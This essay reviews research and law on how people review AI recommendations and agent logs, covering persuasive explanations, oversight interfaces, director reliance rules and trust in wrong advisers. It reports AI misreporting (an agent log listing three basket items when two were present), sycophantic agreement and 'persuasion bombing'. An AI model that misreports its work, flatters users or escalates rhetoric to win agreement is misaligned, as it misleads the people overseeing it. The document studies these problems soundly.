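If explanations persuade people whether or not they are true, making them more persuasive should increase agreement without improving decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a few facts about someone and predicted either whether that person earned above a threshold or whether they would pass a school course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

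Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but an exploratory analysis suggests this didn't help because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least about as much as agreement with right ones. The extremely persuasive text produced less agreement than the neutral text, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

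Participants who read the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, although times varied widely. The explanation appeared word by word, but timing began only once all of it was on the screen, so the wait for the text can't account for the difference. Participants may have been rereading the explanation or arguing with it in their heads. An auditor looking at the timings would have seen longer reviews, but those reviews were no more accurate.

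Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, found that AI-written analysis had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people made predictions with help from a statistical model. In one task, 134 people predicted a person's income, and in the other, 150 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have contributed to the statistical model's prediction. GPT-4 could not see how the statistical model worked, so it was justifying an answer it had been given. The researchers compared people who saw no analysis, saw it one piece at a time, or saw it all at once. Each group had 40 to 61 people, which is too few to rule out modest effects.

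In a second experiment, with 447 people on the income task and 397 on the reoffending task, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which pieces of analysis to show. The algorithm estimated the best answer by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, and picked the analysis most likely to move the reader towards that answer. On the income task, 51% of the analysis it chose supported the AI's recommendation when that recommendation was right, compared with 21% when the recommendation was wrong.

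People who saw the selected analysis accepted fewer wrong recommendations on both tasks than people who saw only the recommendation. They were also significantly more accurate on the income task. On the reoffending task, they were more accurate than people who saw the analysis in other ways, but not clearly more accurate than people who saw no analysis.

The selected analysis was useful because it was more critical when the AI was more likely to be wrong. But participants were to some extent following a second machine, and their decisions depended on how good its guess was. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push people towards any answer, such as harsher treatment of a particular group of defendants. A reviewer who sees only the selected arguments would have no obvious way to detect this.

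### Screening 48 innovations

The income and reoffending tasks used amateurs and old data. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on a real selection problem, in which 228 people screened 48 entries for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects. An earlier paper from the same team, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), lists the screeners as 72 experts and 156 community members. Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written rationale.

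Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. They were also more likely to agree when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. People with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendations.

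Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, which found that recommendations improved decisions on their own but not when they came with a narrative explanation. The two versions disagree about whether people who read the rationales did better than people with no AI. In both, people who read the rationales did no better than people who saw only the recommendation.

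Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newer version, reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without the rationale, compared with 54% for people who hadn't seen its recommendation. Seeing a recommendation accounts for most of the shift. The rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed, making them more willing to accept the AI's rejections, even of entries that an expert panel thought should go through.

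The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. But wrongly rejecting a project is harder to correct than wrongly accepting one, because later rounds can catch a weak project, while a promising one that is rejected may never be reconsidered. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential.

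### An agent's account of its own work

An agent that browses websites or edits files takes many steps, and a reviewer who wasn't watching has to rely on a log or summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser.

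In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work using the ordinary log of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right figure. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

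In the second study, the researchers tried three ways to condense the log: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a *specification*, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The researchers tested each format on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

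Participants who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a sensible process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a sensible process is poor evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of its steps would not show that mistake.

The third study tested a new interface based on the specification. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant screenshot or line of the log. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with this interface and four with the plain log. Half of the answers were wrong.

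| | Plain log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

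The counts in the second and third rows are inferred from the paper's published averages. Participants caught the same number of errors with both interfaces, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer mistaken rejections. They caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but with so few participants the true difference could be zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain log, participants were noticeably less sure of their wrong approvals than of their right ones, so a manager could have asked them which cases to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

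The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the screen showed a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

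### The cost of checking

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford offered a more hopeful account of explanations, arguing that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is too much work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task from scratch, so it isn't surprising that people accepted the AI's answer.

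Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI highlights its proposed route, a person can quickly see whether the route crosses a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

A rough calculation shows why the effort of checking matters. Suppose 5% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer thinks that approving a wrong one is as bad as losing an hour. The average loss from approving without checking is then three minutes. Redoing the task would take ten minutes, so a reviewer thinking only of their own time will skip it. But if the explanation cites a line in a document that lets the reviewer settle the matter in one minute, checking is worthwhile. If the AI improves until only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, the average loss from not checking falls to 18 seconds,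 and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

Later experiments only partly support this argument. The quotations in the DeepMind study presumably made checking easier, but the benefit disappeared once people had more practice. The new interface for reviewing agents also seems to have saved effort, but participants caught no more errors. Making a check easier doesn't help if the check can't reveal the mistake. For example, a reviewer can't find a mistake in the agent's log by looking at a tick copied from that log.

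Some recommendations are also impossible to verify from the material available. Anyone can check that a route leads out of a maze, but no explanation can prove an income prediction right or wrong, because a person's age, education and job don't determine their income. This may be why explanations did so little to improve accuracy in the experiments by Marusich et al. and Li et al. The same problem limits how much explanations can help in hiring, lending and sentencing, where the recommendation is partly a forecast.

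Showing people the evidence on both sides hasn't reliably helped either. "Evaluative AI" is a proposal for systems that offer evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people made no better decisions with such a system than with no AI or other kinds of AI support. People who used it also took longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. In the DeepMind study, showing people two opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate, possibly because they ignored both.

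Some people leave explanations unread to save effort, and others because they would rather not know what they would learn. Making explanations easier to check won't help the second group. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers. They could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to look, and they were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on borrowers repaying.

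### What a useful explanation contains

The best-supported kind of explanation points the reviewer to material that the AI did not write and that could show the recommendation is wrong. For the loan application, an image of the payslip line next to the income figure the AI used would do this, but a sentence about the applicant's stable salary would not.

The AI's explanation should also state the assumptions that its result depends on. Participants in the agent studies liked seeing these, and some used them to find errors. For example, a family in Washington state can reject an aquarium calculation as soon as they read that the agent assumed they lived elsewhere. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which accounts of a successful process tend to leave out. Reviewers can't learn about an omitted fact from the summary, so they still need access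 to the original material.

Overall verdicts, confidence scores and persuasive prose need more justification. They can raise accuracy largely by making people agree more often with a good AI, as the fuller displays in the used-car experiment did. But an organisation that wants reviewers to catch the AI's errors should be wary of anything that makes them agree more often whether the AI is right or wrong.

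Asking the AI for further reasons carries the same risk. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model produces increasingly forceful rhetoric in support of its answer until the person checking it gives in. MIT Sloan recommends checking facts outside the chat, where the model can't respond with more rhetoric.

An explanation can lead people to reject more of an AI's recommendations without making those rejections more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate. People had a legitimate reason to object to how the AI seemed to be deciding, but its recommendation could still be correct.

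An organisation can test the AI's explanations before relying on them. It would have the AI explain past recommendations already known to be right or wrong, then give the recommendations to two similar groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the explanations. If the explanations lead reviewers to accept 90% of right recommendations instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong ones instead of 40%, the gap stays at 40 points, and reviewers are accepting more without getting better at telling right from wrong. If reviewers with explanations still accept 80% of right recommendations but only 25% of wrong ones, the explanations are helping them find errors.

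## Relying on the AI as an adviser

Reviewers often can't check a recommendation themselves. The evidence may be too technical, or the recommendation may be a forecast that no document could prove wrong. Reviewers can still ask whether the adviser is usually right about similar questions, as patients do with their doctors. Company directors rely on advisers at almost every meeting, so courts and legislatures have had to decide when that reliance excuses a director who followed bad advice.

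### When the law protects reliance

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or board committees. Two more conditions apply to advice from outsiders. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's "professional or expert competence", and someone must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, notes that judges apply both conditions strictly, without the leniency of the business judgment rule.

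In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early round of the lawsuit over Michael Ovitz's pay at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed the ways shareholders could defeat this protection. They would have to allege specific facts showing at least one of the following:

- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
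- Nobody took reasonable care in choosing the expert, and the directors were to blame for that.
- The directors overlooked an available fact so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had said.
- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The list does not include bad advice, so a board can follow a well-chosen expert into a terrible deal and keep its protection. The board must actually rely on the advice, however, so commissioning a report and never using it gives no protection.

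Australian directors must do more before relying on advice. Section 189 of the Corporations Act covers information from employees, professional advisers, experts, fellow directors and committees. The director must rely on it in good faith and "after making an independent assessment", taking into account what they know about the company and how complicated its business is. A court then presumes the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

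Germany's rule on relying on advisers comes from a 2011 judgment, *ISION*, rather than a statute. The case concerned a company whose managers had raised capital in a way that courts later declared illegal. A member of the company's supervisory board, who was also a partner in the law firm that worked on the deal, had suggested the method. The managers said they had relied on him and his firm in good faith, but the court rejected this defence. To rely on legal advice, managers must give a full account of the facts to an independent adviser who is qualified to answer the question, and then check that the answer is plausible. Langenbucher describes this check as comparing the advice with one's own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition.

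A plausibility check takes much less work than redoing the analysis, but it catches only errors that look odd. The misread payslip in the earlier loan example would stand out on a trainee's application, but probably not on an accountant's.

As the Star Entertainment case illustrated, directors also have to stop relying on advice when there are warning signs, including signs that ordinary care would have revealed. Bell traces the principle to a 1995 Australian judgment, which borrowed a line from American courts: "The sentinel asleep at his post contributes nothing to the enterprise". The rule only helps if warning signs reach the person relying on the advice. A reviewer who never learns how earlier recommendations turned out may trust a bad adviser for years without breaking the rule.

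A competent adviser may have a reason to slant its advice. In 2011 the ambulance company Rural/Metro sold itself to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus for $17.25 a share. RBC, the bank advising its board, was also trying to lend Warburg the money for the purchase. RBC did not tell the directors about its last-minute lobbying, and it lowered its valuation of the company, which made Warburg's bid look better. A judge later valued the shares at $21.42. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $76 million against the bank and held that directors overseeing a sale must take active steps to identify and respond to their advisers' conflicts of interest.

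### Applying the tests to an AI

Advice from an AI fails the first step of the Australian test, because section 189 protects reliance on people. Bell points out that the statute defines an expert as a person and requires that person to have given or prepared the advice. Directors can't delegate a decision to an AI either, since the section on delegation also refers to persons. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales announced that an AI called Alice Ing would advise its board, but a director who followed Alice's advice could not use section 189 as a defence. Delaware's statute also refers to advice from a "person".

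Employees and consultants often use an AI and pass on the result under their own names. The director is then relying on a person, but Bell thinks the director may need grounds to believe that this person uses AI competently. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report, how they obtained the information, how they verified it and whether they consider it reliable. Without that disclosure, a director may think an experienced analyst has judged the matter when the analyst has only forwarded a chatbot's answer.

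An adviser's competence and how carefully it was selected matter more than whether it is legally a person, which has no bearing on how often its advice is wrong. The reviewer has usually had no part in choosing the AI, so someone else in the organisation needs to have tested it and told the reviewer what they found. The Real Estate Institute announced that Alice had an IQ of 155, which wouldn't help a board member who wanted to know how often Alice misstates tenancy law. Delaware's test is more useful because it concerns competence in the matter at hand, and a system that summarises contracts well may be poor at valuing companies.

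The business that supplies or configures an AI may gain from a particular answer, even though the AI itself doesn't earn fees as RBC did. An insurer could tune a system to deny more claims, and a lender could tune one to approve more loans. A chatbot may also tend to agree with its user, which makes its agreement weak evidence that the user is right.

A recent Delaware case shows how someone can use an AI adviser to pursue a goal they have already chosen. The South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised the sellers another $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to $250 million. Under the contract, the studio's leaders stayed in control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. When projections for the studio's next game suggested that Krafton would have to pay, Krafton's chief executive,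 Changhan Kim, feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and asked an AI chatbot to help him plan a "takeover".

Krafton then locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and dismissed its three leaders. Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and that the reasons it later gave for the dismissals were pretexts. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment by the length of time he had been out of the job. She left any damages for a second phase of the case.

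The ruling is about a broken contract, so it doesn't settle when directors may rely on AI. But by the court's account, Kim wanted help with a takeover, and an adviser's help with carrying out a plan isn't evidence that the plan is sound. Bell cites the opinion when he warns of AI's "sycophantic agreement". Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's commentary on the case, warns that courts may treat executives' prompts as evidence and that legal privilege may not protect them. Such prompts could tell an auditor more than a note that someone "consulted AI", because they show whether the person asked what was wrong with the plan.

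The hardest condition for an AI to meet is that the director must be able to assess its advice. Bell asks how anyone can assess advice independently when nobody knows what data it rests on or how the system reached it. Langenbucher gives the example of a board deciding whether to list its company on the stock market. An AI might base its forecast of the share price on the hours of sunshine or the number of coffee shops near the exchange. Directors could ask a human expert why coffee shops matter and judge the answer, but if the AI is opaque, they might not even know that coffee shops had affected the forecast. A chatbot will answer questions about its reasons, but its answers may be persuasive whether or not they are true.

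The objection that an AI system is opaque is strongest for forecasts, because opacity matters less when the reviewer can test the recommendation itself. A loan officer can compare an AI's income figure with a payslip without knowing how the AI works. Directors can't observe a lawyer's thinking either, and they assess legal advice partly by checking it against the documents and asking a second lawyer. Reviewers who can't test a recommendation have to rely on what they know about the adviser's record.

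### Another tool, a new rule or a higher duty

One way to fit AI into existing law is to treat it as a tool, like a spreadsheet. Courts have always assumed that decisions directors make with tools are the directors' own, provided the tool meets the market standard and they use it properly. Langenbucher notes that on this view the board still makes the decision even if it follows the AI more or less blindly. Oddly, the law would then require less engagement from a board when an AI recommends a merger than when a banker does.

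Treating the AI as an expert would require more care, but Langenbucher thinks this comparison fails as well. The law guards against faulty tools with quality standards and against mistaken experts with critical discussion. AI goes wrong in other ways, for example by relying on a correlation that no longer holds, and talking with the directors won't reliably reveal this. She argues that the law needs to re-examine its assumption that humans make the decisions, though she doesn't think this necessarily requires fundamental change. Locke and Bird, two Australian scholars whom Bell cites, suggest that legislators may need to amend the reliance rules as more advice comes from machines.

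Some scholars think AI will raise the standard for being informed. O'Malley expects courts to ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have helped it, and Möslein suggests that the duty to be informed may grow into a duty to obtain an AI's predictions. Locke and Bird warn that directors may breach one duty by following an AI they can't assess and another by ignoring an AI that has more information than they do.

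Bell suggests that directors, especially those dealing with large volumes of data, ask whether they have used suitable AI programs to support or check their own view. But he thinks it "may well be too prescriptive" to expect boards to consult everything an AI could find. The main question, in his view, is still whether directors have "sufficient and reliable information to make an informed decision".

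Bell seems right to be cautious about a duty to consult AI. Such a duty would improve decisions only if directors could tell when to follow the AI's advice. A board that feared a lawsuit could ask a chatbot for its opinion and file the answer, much as boards came to do with fairness opinions from banks.

### Learning from an adviser's record

The legal tests assume that people who know an adviser is incompetent will rely on it less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.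 In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The first two experiments used a fifth question that the participant was unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. The third used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question after a conversation:

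| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | AI had been right 4 times out of 4 | AI had been right 2 times out of 4 | AI had been right 0 times out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People who learned the right answers relied more on the AI with the better record, while those who didn't relied on a useless AI about as much as on a perfect one. In the last row, reliance was 10 points higher for the worse AI, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

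Feedback didn't make people fully rational. In the first experiment, 61% still adopted the AI's answer after seeing it get four out of four questions wrong. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Four questions are too few to be certain that the AI is always wrong, but they are enough to justify a lot of suspicion about its next answer.

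The 67% of participants who gave in to the AI in the third experiment are more worrying for sign-off. They had the right answer, were 95% confident in it on average, and gave it up because an AI with a perfect record argued against it. Among people who hadn't seen that record, 38% gave in. So feedback helped people recognise a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Trusting an adviser with a good record is usually sensible, but people can't tell from the record which recommendation is wrong.

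Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. After the first experiment, those with the always-wrong AI rated two explanations on a seven-point scale of likelihood. The AI having made errors averaged 5.7, and someone having instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation, averaged 5.9. People who can't tell incompetence from a hidden instruction will struggle to spot an AI version of RBC's conflict of interest.

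The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants, and gave everyone feedback. A perfect record on the first four questions, rather than two out of four, raised the AI's success on the fifth from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, the rise was from 45% to 51%, which could be chance.

Participants in these experiments couldn't look anything up, and most were students with little at stake. The AI also tried to persuade them, which an ordinary system may not do. A professional who works with one system for months would see more of its mistakes, but only if someone tells them which recommendations were wrong.

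*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, tested the effect of early errors in a more ordinary checking task. Its 2,784 participants compared greenhouse gas figures suggested by an AI with tables from company reports. The first three suggestions were all right for some people and all wrong for others, but this had no meaningful effect on how well people reviewed the next seven. Participants apparently had to spot the early errors themselves, and they couldn't lower their trust in the AI because of errors they hadn't noticed. Across the task, they caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

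### Labels and attitudes

If reliance doesn't depend on the adviser's competence, it may depend on things that are easier to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's five-part exercise. The teachers had a list of which parts were correct. Some saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

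| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points from the fair mark | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were further from the fair one if they thought an AI had given it. The gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger after adjusting for differences between teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Teachers also had plenty of trouble correcting marks they thought a colleague had given. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points out, and roughly half of that error remained on average with either label.

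The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers thinking the AI was more able, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as *less* able than a colleague in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The experiment changed only the label, so it shows that teachers can review the same mistake differently because of who supposedly made it, but not how they would respond to an AI with a known error rate.

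The reviewer's general opinion of AI also matters. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the annotation task. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more correct suggestions. But four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If the system were nearly always right, they could easily lose more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by catching errors.

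### Advice that people ignore

In other studies, professionals relied on AI too little. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

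Some professionals worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had. They followed both kinds equally, but not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Those with advice earned no more than those who worked alone, though most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

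The Commission's own accounts of the study give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were "just as likely" to follow an AI whether or not it was fair, which could suggest that they deferred to the AI in both cases. An earlier EU Policy Lab article (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice", which fits the figures better. The advice still had some influence. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

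People who followed both AIs equally may still have been paying attention. In the researchers' tests, the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%), so someone who cared only about pay had no reason to prefer the fair AI. Wanting to prevent discrimination was a reason to prefer it, but the results show little sign that people acted on that. In later interviews, professionals said they needed feedback on how well they and the AI were performing, and clearer guidance on when to override it.

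Radiologists have also given an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave their own readings too much weight relative to the AI's estimates. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both were based on the same image.

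That second mistake can make a reviewer far too confident. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. But if the same blurred patches on X-rays always mislead them both, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

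Expertise may make people more likely to ignore advice. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, the AI was right 80% of the time, more often than either of the groups using it, trained tutors and people recruited online. Chen and colleagues found that the tutors more often rejected its correct verdicts, while the online group more often accepted its wrong ones. The online group was still more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right.

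These results fit the experiments in which people trusted a useless AI. Jones and colleagues found that participants gave in less often when they had been confident in their first answer. Students who are unsure about a physics puzzle have little basis for rejecting an AI's argument, whereas a recruiter has preferences and a radiologist has years of practice to draw on. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they or the AI are more likely to be right.

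### What a reviewer needs to know about the adviser

The most important fact about an adviser is how often it is wrong on the kind of case under review. An overall error rate can hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 insurance claims, 900 routine and 100 involving rare conditions. It gets 2% of the routine claims and 32% of the rare ones wrong, which makes 50 errors and an overall error rate of 5%. A reviewer working alone would get 15% of either kind wrong.

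| What the reviewer does | Errors on routine claims | Errors on rare claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every claim alone | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Follows the AI on every claim | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Follows the AI on routine claims and decides rare ones alone | 18 | 15 | 33 |

A reviewer who knows only that the AI is 95% accurate would sensibly follow it every time and make 50 errors. Knowing the two separate rates cuts the errors to 33, even though the reviewer is no better at checking a claim. The reviewer also needs a realistic estimate of their own error rate. If they got 40% of the rare claims wrong, they would do better to follow the AI on those too, or to send them to a specialist.

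A reviewer who relies on the AI in this way is making a judgment about the adviser. This may be the best policy available, but the reviewer is still rubber-stamping each routine claim, since they would approve the 18 wrong recommendations too. An organisation that works this way should record that it accepts the system's advice on routine claims because the system is wrong about 2% of the time. It would not be honest to record that "a doctor reviewed this claim".

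An error rate also needs to be based on enough cases. If an AI has made no mistakes in 20 past cases of a certain kind, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 100 cases without a mistake, the limit falls to about 3%. A separate error rate matters most for rare cases, but it also takes longest to measure for them. The measured rate may also no longer apply when the supplier changes the model. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

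A reviewer needs some facts about the AI to judge when its past record may not apply. *ISION* requires managers to tell their lawyer everything relevant, and a reviewer likewise needs to know what information the AI was given. A system with an excellent record on complete patient files may do badly when half of a file is missing. The reviewer should also know who configured the AI and whether they benefit from a particular answer, since someone may have changed its instructions after it was tested. It also helps to know whether the AI used the same evidence as the reviewer, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a shared error for confirmation.

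Most reviewers can't learn how reliable the AI is by looking at one case at a time. Someone has to score a sample of past recommendations against the right answers, sort the results by type of case and show them to the reviewers. When the right answer takes years to emerge, as it can with a loan or a prison sentence, the organisation may have to use a second expert's opinion until then, which will sometimes be wrong too.

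## A view formed beforehand and reasons written afterwards

An approval looks the same whether the reviewer reached the AI's conclusion independently or went along with it. To tell these apart, an organisation can have reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation, or ask them for reasons afterwards. Only the first method prevents reviewers from tailoring what they write to the recommendation.

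Suppose an insurance assessor has to estimate how long a house will take to repair after a fire. The assessor looks at the photographs and writes down 40 days. The AI then recommends 70, and the assessor settles on 67. If the file held only the last two figures, an auditor might think the assessor and the AI had reached similar estimates independently. The first figure shows that the assessor raised the estimate by 27 days after seeing the AI's recommendation.

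If the assessor had only written a reason afterwards, it might have read, "Smoke damage to the wiring makes 67 days realistic." The sentence would be the same whether the assessor had spotted the wiring at the start or had gone looking for something to justify a number close to 70.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) describes a model in which people who notice a conflict between possible answers start to think harder, but not always usefully. Some *rationalise*, putting the effort into justifying the answer that came to mind first. Others hold that answer back and consider alternatives. Both groups can produce a long and fluent argument, so a reader can't tell from the quality of the writing which kind of thinking led to it.

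### A weight of 0.9

Researchers measure the pull of advice with the "weight of advice" mentioned earlier, which comes from experiments on how people use advice from other people. It is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) = (67 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.9

A weight of 0 means the assessor ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the assessor adopted its figure. A weight of 0.9 is very high by ordinary standards. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even when averaging the two opinions would have been more accurate. If the assessor had moved a third of the way, the final figure would have been 50.

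Still, a high weight is not necessarily a fault. The assessor's weight is 0.9 whether the repairs take 72 days or 45. If they take 72, following the AI cut the assessor's error from 32 days to 5. If they take 45, it raised the error from 5 days to 22.

The weight on the AI's advice that makes the combined estimate most accurate depends on how accurate the assessor and the AI each are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, that weight is *h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²), where *h* and *a* are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the human and the AI. For an assessor who is typically 30 days out and an AI that is typically 10 days out, the weight is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9.

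The average weight an assessor gives to advice doesn't measure how well they distinguish good advice from bad, so an auditor needs to look at the weights for each separately. An assessor who averages 0.9 on good advice and 0.2 on bad advice is exercising judgment, while one who averages 0.5 on both looks more moderate but isn't distinguishing between them.

The measure is unreliable when the first answer is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 68, is advised 70 and ends at 72 has a weight of 2. The measure also treats the whole change as an effect of the advice, although people sometimes improve an answer just by looking again. Separating the two effects would require a comparison group that reconsiders without advice.

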